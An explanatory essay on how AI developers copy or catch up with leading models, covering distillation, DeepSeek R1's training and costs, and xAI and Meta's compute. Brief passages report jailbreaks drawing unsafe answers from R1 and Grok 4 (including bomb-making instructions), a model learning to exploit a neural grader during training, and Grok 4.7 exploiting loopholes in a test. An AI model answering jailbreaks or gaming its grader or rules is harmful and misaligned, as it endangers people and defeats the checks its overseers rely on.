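The footnote described the result more accurately than the headline did. LMSYS had GPT-4 mark answers to 80 questions out of ten, and Vicuna got 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. But when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with LLaMA, the model it was fine-tuned from, LLaMA got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. LLaMA often ignored the question and still got about three quarters of Vicuna's marks, so the 92% is weak evidence that Vicuna was nearly as good as ChatGPT. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was poor at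 judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning.

People took the results seriously anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, saw Alpaca's low cost as a threat to companies like OpenAI and expected more such projects, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. OpenAI's terms already banned customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research. Stanford soon took its public demo offline, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Taori and colleagues had recognised that publishing the recipe would show bad actors what was possible, but thought researchers would gain more from it.

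### How distillation works

Copying a closed model takes four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, which can come from people or from another model.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. It tests the student on prompts that were not in the training data.

The classic version gives the student more than answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students on all the probabilities that a teacher assigned, including those for wrong answers. A network first gives each option i a score, zᵢ, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

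qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so that the student can learn from differences between very unlikely options. The student then minimises this loss, where q(k) is the teacher's probability for option k and p(k) is the student's:

L = −Σₖ q(k) log p(k)

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Tanzania is", and the teacher gives Dodoma 70%, Dar es Salaam 20% and Arusha 10%. A student that gives them 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.89. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.80, only when the student's percentages match the teacher's exactly. For a longer answer, the developer adds up the losses at every token. The developer can also mix in the ordinary loss on known correct answers.

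A customer of a closed model usually sees only text. If the teacher answers "Dodoma", the student's loss is just −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training pushes its probability for Dodoma towards 100%. The student never finds out that the teacher had doubts, or that it thought Dar es Salaam twice as likely as Arusha. For a whole answer, the text-only loss is:

L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here s is the prompt and tⱼ is the jth token of the answer. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood that the student model assigns to the teacher's answer. Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained this way.

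The missing probabilities can contain a lot of useful information. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. They also note that these probabilities show what the network has learned about how things resemble each other. In one experiment, a small network trained normally to read handwritten digits made 146 errors. When it also learned from a larger network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67.

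They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted one number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits. They used the test to choose the adjustment, which inflates the result a bit, but a student trained only on the teacher's final answers could not have recognised the 3s at all.

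A developer can recover some of the lost information by asking the same question many times. Seven in ten answers about Tanzania would be Dodoma, two would be Dar es Salaam, and the average loss would approach the loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities. Long answers require far more samples because there are so many possible answers. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained translation models on a single translation of each sentence from a teacher model. Between German and English, that translation had, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Training on it still worked well, and for English to German it beat matching the teacher's probabilities word by word. A student can therefore learn a lot from the teacher's text, even though the text is a poor record of what the teacher knows.

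### When the student writes and the teacher grades

A student that only reads its teacher's answers never sees its own mistakes. Once it writes a wrong word, it has to continue from a sentence that the teacher would not have written, and it may go further wrong. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then works out how likely it would have been to write each token, and the student shifts towards the teacher's preferences. A common loss for this is the reverse KL divergence:

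L = Σₖ p(k) log [p(k)/q(k)]

The student's own probabilities now do the weighting, so the loss punishes it most for writing things that the teacher considers very unlikely.

This method is common in 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of the developers' technical reports. To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains and then distilled them into one model. Nvidia did something similar with more than ten teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. The method appeals to developers because a teacher can grade every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team reported better results than with reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the chip-hours.

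Most of these teachers are the developer's own models, often the same size as the student, so the word "distillation" in a technical report is not evidence that the developer copied a rival. This form of distillation would also be hard to use on a rival's closed model, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and companies that sell access to a model generally hide them. Developers still copy closed models mostly by training on the text those models produce.

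### What the imitations had learned

Within weeks, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the claims of near-parity with ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained their own imitations from three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT and other public sources.

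At first the imitations seemed impressive. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But training on more imitation data barely improved the ratings. On benchmarks for general knowledge, factual questions and programming, it brought no improvement over plain LLaMA, and some scores fell.

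Natural Questions, a test of facts about people, places and things in Wikipedia, shows the problem most clearly. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training after the base model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at answering factual questions. Narrow imitation worked, closing nearly two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The larger model also scored higher than the smaller one in every row. Across their benchmarks, Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model improved results far more than extra imitation data did.

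The crowd workers had mostly been rewarding style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation trained on the most data did the same 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which is another reason to distrust Vicuna's 90% figure.

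The imitations also copied some of ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text than plain LLaMA because they had learned to decline requests in a similar way to ChatGPT. A developer can therefore reproduce a leading model's polite refusals with little effort, without doing any of the testing behind them.

The study was limited to base models of up to 13 billion parameters, and ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training. It also tested only the simplest method, training on the teacher's answers. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that cleverer ways of choosing prompts, or using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning, might work better.

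### What reasoning traces changed

It is still true that a follower with a weak base model cannot make up the difference by training on a small set of a rival's answers. The text Meta used to pre-train LLaMA was more than 6,000 times the size of even the largest imitation dataset in the Berkeley study.

The more pessimistic conclusion, that cheap imitation does little for harder skills such as problem solving, has held up less well. The version of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces in January 2025 came close to R1 in competition mathematics. Hugging Face describes the method as plain training on the teacher's text, which is basically how Alpaca was trained. But Alpaca learned mainly from short answers, while reasoning traces set out the steps that lead to an answer and so contain much more of the teacher's method. Qwen2.5 was also a much better base model than the one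 Alpaca started from.

This contradicts the Berkeley study less than it seems to. Competition mathematics is a narrow skill, and imitation had already worked for another narrow skill, trivia, in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues also predicted that a developer with a base model as good as its rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour without paying for expensive training examples. The companies in the distillation campaigns reported in 2026 fit that description much better than a few students with a leaked model do.

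Alpaca appeared three and a half months after ChatGPT, and Vicuna two weeks after that, but these imitations copied only a style and some narrow skills. OpenAI released GPT-4 the day after Stanford announced Alpaca, and by SemiAnalysis's dating it had finished training GPT-4 around August 2022. The imitations therefore can't have prompted GPT-4, and OpenAI already had a better model in private than the one they imitated. After Vicuna, open-weight models took another sixteen months to pass even GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks.

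## DeepSeek R1 and the reproduction of OpenAI's o1

The students who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 could train on its answers. DeepSeek had much less to work with when it set out to match o1, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, the most useful part of its output. DeepSeek still matched o1 in competition mathematics within about four months, then published its method and weights. It was following OpenAI, but it probably built the capability through its own training, and the evidence that it copied o1's reasoning is weak.

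### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained the basic idea, which was to use reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose with more of this training and with more computing time per problem. OpenAI also published results for the full o1, which customers couldn't use yet. The full model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 45% for o1-preview and 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

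In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say which problems it had trained the model on, how it had scored the attempts or how big the model was. Customers could see only a model-written summary of the chain of thought, not the raw version. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw version for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it didn't train the model to make that text presentable. It also gave "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the raw version.

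That last reason makes sense, because a student model learns from its teacher's text. OpenAI did publish a few full chains of thought from o1-preview, which could show a rival what the reasoning looked like but were far too few to train on.

Rivals already had work to build on, though. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

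### How long the followers took

The first Chinese reasoning models appeared that autumn. The full o1 followed on 5 December, according to Brain Drip's *OpenAI o1*.

| Released | Model | Developer | Since o1-preview | Since the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – | – |
| Late November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 2 to 2.5 months | – |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2 to 2.5 months | – |
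| 5 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 2.8 months | – |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | about 4 months | 1 to 2 months |
| End of January 2025 | s1 | University researchers | 4.6 months | 1.9 months |

DeepSeek's preview followed OpenAI's by a little over two months, and its full release followed OpenAI's by only six weeks. The six-week figure understates the lag, because OpenAI had already shown the capability in September, when it published the full o1's scores. DeepSeek released R1 about 4.3 months after that.

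Even that may be too favorable to DeepSeek outside mathematics. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 initially scored 12.1 points below o1, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until an update in May 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with the December version of o1. The DeepSeek team took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

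| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 80 | 75 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1's well-known lead over o1 on the 2024 AIME was less than a tenth of one problem. R1 scored slightly below o1 on the 2025 problems, which came out after R1 was trained. DeepSeek had removed text that overlapped with the older tests from the training data, but acknowledged that paraphrased questions could have remained.

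R1 trailed o1 most in factual knowledge, where DeepSeek's base model was already weak. The imitations of 2023 had the same problem. The November previews were even more uneven. QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on the 2024 AIME with a score of 50%, but scored only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview.

R1 and Kimi k1.5 both learned to reason through reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes, but s1 used a much cheaper method. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The resulting model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, also beating o1-preview. OpenAI kept its own reasoning traces secret, but developers could still teach a model to reason with the traces Google let users see.

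### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, a model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts network, which divides much of its work among many small sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was also a follower, scoring 94.1 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues used for that period, just below the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

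The team first trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it worked solutions. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts, each giving its reasoning before the answer. A program checked mathematical answers against the known solution and ran computer code against test cases. The model received rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but nothing graded the reasoning. The team avoided using another neural network to grade the attempts because a model can learn to exploit that network's mistakes during long training.

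DeepSeek researchers had published the learning rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in early 2024. It compares attempts at the same problem. If the G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem.

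The full rule also limits how far the model can move. Training maximises the average, over many problems, of:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ]

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability under the version that wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning ε was 10, so a correct attempt stopped adding to J once the model had become 11 times as likely to write it. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model:

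Dᵢ = uᵢ − log uᵢ − 1

In this formula, uᵢ is the reference copy's probability for the attempt divided by the updated model's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The model could still change a lot over a long run, because the penalty was weak, with β at 0.001, and the team replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

PPO, an older method, uses a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO doesn't, which saves memory and computing power. The team found that PPO with its default setting did much worse than GRPO on a small model, but nearly matched it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it used fewer resources and was easier to use.

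R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. The team was particularly struck by a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait" after step 8,000. But they had doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both scores and answer lengths jumped then, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

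The method works only if the base model sometimes gets the right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no useful progress on AIME. The team blamed the models' tendency to repeat themselves in long answers.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To turn it into a usable product, the team went through four more stages:

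1. They fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after human annotators and DeepSeek's own models had made them more readable.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They used the result to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
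4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Most of the mathematical skill came from R1-Zero's training, and the later stages mainly made the model pleasant to use. They raised the AIME score by only two points, to 79.8%, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. But the score on AlpacaEval, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

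### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The team also tested whether a smaller developer would do better to copy R1 or to repeat its training. They trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
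|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On every test, the distilled model scored higher than the one trained with reinforcement learning, with a 25.6-point lead on AIME. The reinforcement learning model only reached about the level of Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The team thinks reinforcement learning would improve the distilled model further.

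This result is the best evidence from the case that copying is worthwhile if someone else has already trained the teacher model. The student model still scored below R1 on all four tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The experiment also shows how valuable hidden reasoning traces can be. DeepSeek made its own freely available, and its licence lets anyone train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, while OpenAI kept its ban on using its outputs to train rival models.

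### What R1 cost

DeepSeek calculated its costs by multiplying hours of use on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It published V3's figures in December 2024 but didn't publish R1's until September 2025, when the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
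| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

R1 itself accounts for about $294,000, or 5% of the total cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of the model at $300,000 in its subheading, although the article adds about $6 million for the base model.

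DeepSeek's report that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours looks plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and design that training should take about 2.5 million. This is only a partial check, because anyone can confirm the size of a published model but not how much text its developer trained it on.

V3 was also efficient by the standards of its time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours, about 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and with similar or worse results. R1's efficiency relative to o1 is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, but calls its figure for o1 speculative and thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

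These figures cover only successful runs. DeepSeek said that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. The R1 figure leaves out trials on smaller models and several failed approaches, and neither figure includes salaries.

Such experiments can use a lot of compute. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports testing four learning rates for a single post-training stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of the total DeepSeek counted for R1.

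DeepSeek's figures are probably honest, but $5.87 million is the cost of running a training method that already works. It isn't an estimate of what a newcomer would have to spend to match o1, and it isn't comparable with OpenAI's whole research budget. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were.

### The dispute over R1's training data

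In January 2025, according to Scientific American, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. The magazine says DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text already there.

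DeepSeek says in the paper that it pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase. It also says that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

V3-Base is very unlikely to have learned from o1 in this way. Its training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so any OpenAI text in the data would have come from older models. DeepSeek also couldn't have bought o1's raw reasoning later, because OpenAI didn't sell it.

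As further evidence, the team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This shows that the method can improve reasoning without any help from o1, but it doesn't rule out that R1 had such help. The score was also far below R1's 79.8%.

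Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's answer "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

Outsiders could test the weights and try the recipe. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". But DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, the only thing it could release to settle the dispute. A critic of the *Nature* paper argues in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that journals and developers should require structured documentation of data and independent audits, which would have helped here.

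The accusation that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning therefore looks weak, but DeepSeek acknowledges the broader claim that some OpenAI text ended up in its training data. Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek in 2026 of distilling Claude.

### The safety work that came later

DeepSeek matched o1 more closely in mathematics than in safeguards. OpenAI reported at launch that o1-preview resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, much better than GPT-4o. On one safety test, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and o1-preview scored 0.84. OpenAI's system card for o1 also covers attacks by outside testers.

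DeepSeek's own tests showed the opposite pattern. With jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 gave them 85.9% of the time. Adding an outside filter, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, cut R1's rate to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them without a filter gets the model with the 85.9% rate. The two companies used different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the change within each company is still informative.

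DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, after which nobody could recall the model. It added details about safety to the paper eight months later, in response to reviewers. At least some of the safety testing also took place after the release, since it included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which didn't exist in January.

### What was new, and who used it

The goal and the general approach came from OpenAI. DeepSeek was also well prepared, because it had published GRPO before o1 appeared and was about to finish a strong base model. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to train V3's chat version, so it must have had a working reasoning model by December 2024. DeepSeek took four months with these advantages, and a developer starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

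DeepSeek's main contribution was to show publicly that a good base model can learn to reason from automatically checked answers, without human examples of reasoning. OpenAI may have discovered the same thing privately. DeepSeek also made the process cheaper and gave away a model that others could study. OpenAI remained ahead, having already previewed o3, o1's successor, in December, but Altman promised to bring some releases forward in response to R1.

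Many others used what DeepSeek had published. Sun said almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. Several Chinese companies also began releasing open weights, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its closed approach with ERNIE 4.5.

Meta reportedly set up war rooms in response to DeepSeek, but it wasn't one of the leading companies at the time. The leaders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they adopted DeepSeek's methods or already had something better.

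## xAI and Meta: large computing budgets without a lasting lead

xAI and Meta had the money to buy chips by the hundred thousand. As American companies, they never faced the bans on advanced chips that DeepSeek's chief executive blamed for holding his company back. Critics have accused both companies of taking safety too lightly. xAI led on some measures for about a month in 2025, and Meta has not led at all. Their records suggest that being less cautious doesn't secure a lasting lead, even for a developer with ample money.

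### The Colossus sites and the largest training runs

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, eight years after OpenAI's founding. By September 2024 it had the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1 in Memphis. Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. Colossus 1 grew from 25,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 100,000 by September and 200,000 in February 2025. It remained the largest until June 2025, when a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle opened with 300,000. xAI then built Colossus 2, which reached 280,000 by October 2025 and 560,000 by April 2026.

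Whether Colossus 2 has since become the largest site depends on whether sites are ranked by power or by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it second in November, with 946 megawatts against 1,037 for New Carlisle, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists it as the largest by computing capacity. Both can be true because some chips do more computing per watt. The difference in power is well within the error of the estimates.

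A big site lets a developer run one very big training job, and xAI did exactly that. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations each developer used for the final training run of its large models:

| Model | Developer | Operations (× 10²⁵) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 | Low |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 3.0 | High |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 | High |
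| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2, unfinished | High |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 | Low |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 15 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 46 | High |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 50 | – |

Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 15 times as much training compute as Grok 2 and was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI gives the Grok 4 figure on a separate page and calls that training run the largest known. As of September 2025, the Grok 4 figure was still the largest published estimate.

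Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. That is about 84 times what DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together, at nearly the same hourly price for chips. Epoch AI warns that it relied largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true figure could be quite different.

These numbers make xAI look like the richest developer in the world, which it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer actually used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined:

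| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

xAI came last of the five, with about a third of OpenAI's total. It could still own a record-breaking site because it kept nearly everything in one place. The two Colossus sites account for about 560,000 of its 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rented theirs from several cloud companies.

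xAI and Meta had large computing budgets compared with DeepSeek or Mistral, but smaller ones than the three companies they were trying to beat. This makes them a weaker test of the claim, but not a worthless one, because xAI had enough computing power for the largest known training run.

### Grok 4's month in front

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Musk called it the smartest AI in the world. Some of the evidence was good. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, checked the model on questions that xAI had not seen and confirmed its scores. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4 got 15.9%, nearly double the score of the next best model, Claude Opus 4, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm independent of xAI, also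 put Grok 4 first on its overall index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

xAI's most publicised result was weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, it reported 44.4%, but this was for Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. The ordinary model scored 38.6% with access to tools such as web search, against 26.9% for Gemini and 24.9% for o3. That would still be a large lead, but xAI ran the tests itself and the benchmark's own leaderboard hadn't listed them.

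Grok 4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index very narrowly for 29 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Its lead on ARC-AGI-2 lasted longer. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% at its release, against roughly 16% for Grok 4. But Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle, while GPT-5 cost $0.73. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Grok 4 led by only 68% to 65.7%, at about twice the price.

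The ARC-AGI-2 score counts as frontier pushing because no developer had shown one like it, but it is a narrow example. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models ten months earlier, and xAI took that approach further on one kind of puzzle by spending heavily on it. Meanwhile, users complained that Grok 4 made simple mistakes in code, and an outside tester found that it struggled with a 170-page PDF.

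xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and published a short model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, hackers got the model to explain how to make bombs, and it answered "Hitler" when users asked for its surname.

### Grok's return to the leading group in 2026

Over the next year, Grok fell well behind and then recovered quickly. In early June 2026, only two developers had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 17 July, six did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 60, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Kimi K3 with 57. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI.

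Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Opus 5 on 63 and Claude Fable 5 on 62. Grok 4.6 scored five points more than Grok 4.5, which has 56 on the same version of the index. Using Grok 4.5's original score would show a gain of seven points in five weeks, but the firm revised the index on 6 August and says that better grading raised scores slightly. Grok 4.3 scores 38 on the revised index, so xAI had been much further behind with that model.

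Claude Fable 5 came out in June and still beat Grok 4.6 in August, so xAI trailed the best public model by about two months on this index. Most open-weight developers were much further behind, although the index gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, which Grok is good at. xAI's own figures put Grok 4.6 first on one measure of office work, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With Focus On Agentic AI*. Artificial Analysis gives it the same score but ranks it behind Claude Opus 5.

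A larger revision in September made the overall scores incomparable again. One of the tests in the new version, a set of 657 business tasks, still had Grok 4.6 close to the top, with 66.7% against 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. A model gets zero for any task in which it breaks a guardrail, so xAI's model can evidently follow rules when the score depends on it. (The later Grok 4.7 did badly on Gray Swan's test of whether models exploit loopholes.)

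xAI now competes mostly on price. Grok 4.5 did coding tasks almost as well as Claude Fable 5 on one Artificial Analysis index, for $2.49 a task instead of $11.80, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). It was less impressive at fixing real software bugs, where it managed 53% to Fable 5's 70%. Its hallucination rate also rose from 25% with Grok 4.3 to 54%. Coming close to the leaders' results at a fraction of the price is what fast followers do, so xAI was following in 2026 even though it had enough chips to try something else.

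xAI also had more chips than it needed. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which Musk had been calling "evil" three months earlier, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). An analyst told Axios that Grok had never gained enough users to fill the site's capacity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* puts the price at $1.25 billion a month and says the deal soon extended to part of Colossus 2.

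The lease was an unusual way for a follower, ranked near the bottom of the Safety Index, to speed up a leader ranked at the top. It came too late to help train Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's employees were already using in February, but it relieved Anthropic's severe shortage of computing power for its customers.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta was close to the frontier in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4o, which was released two months earlier. Meta released the weights for free, so any company with enough chips could run a model of roughly GPT-4o's class. But DeepSeek matched or beat Llama 3.1 within five months, using about an eleventh of the chip-hours.

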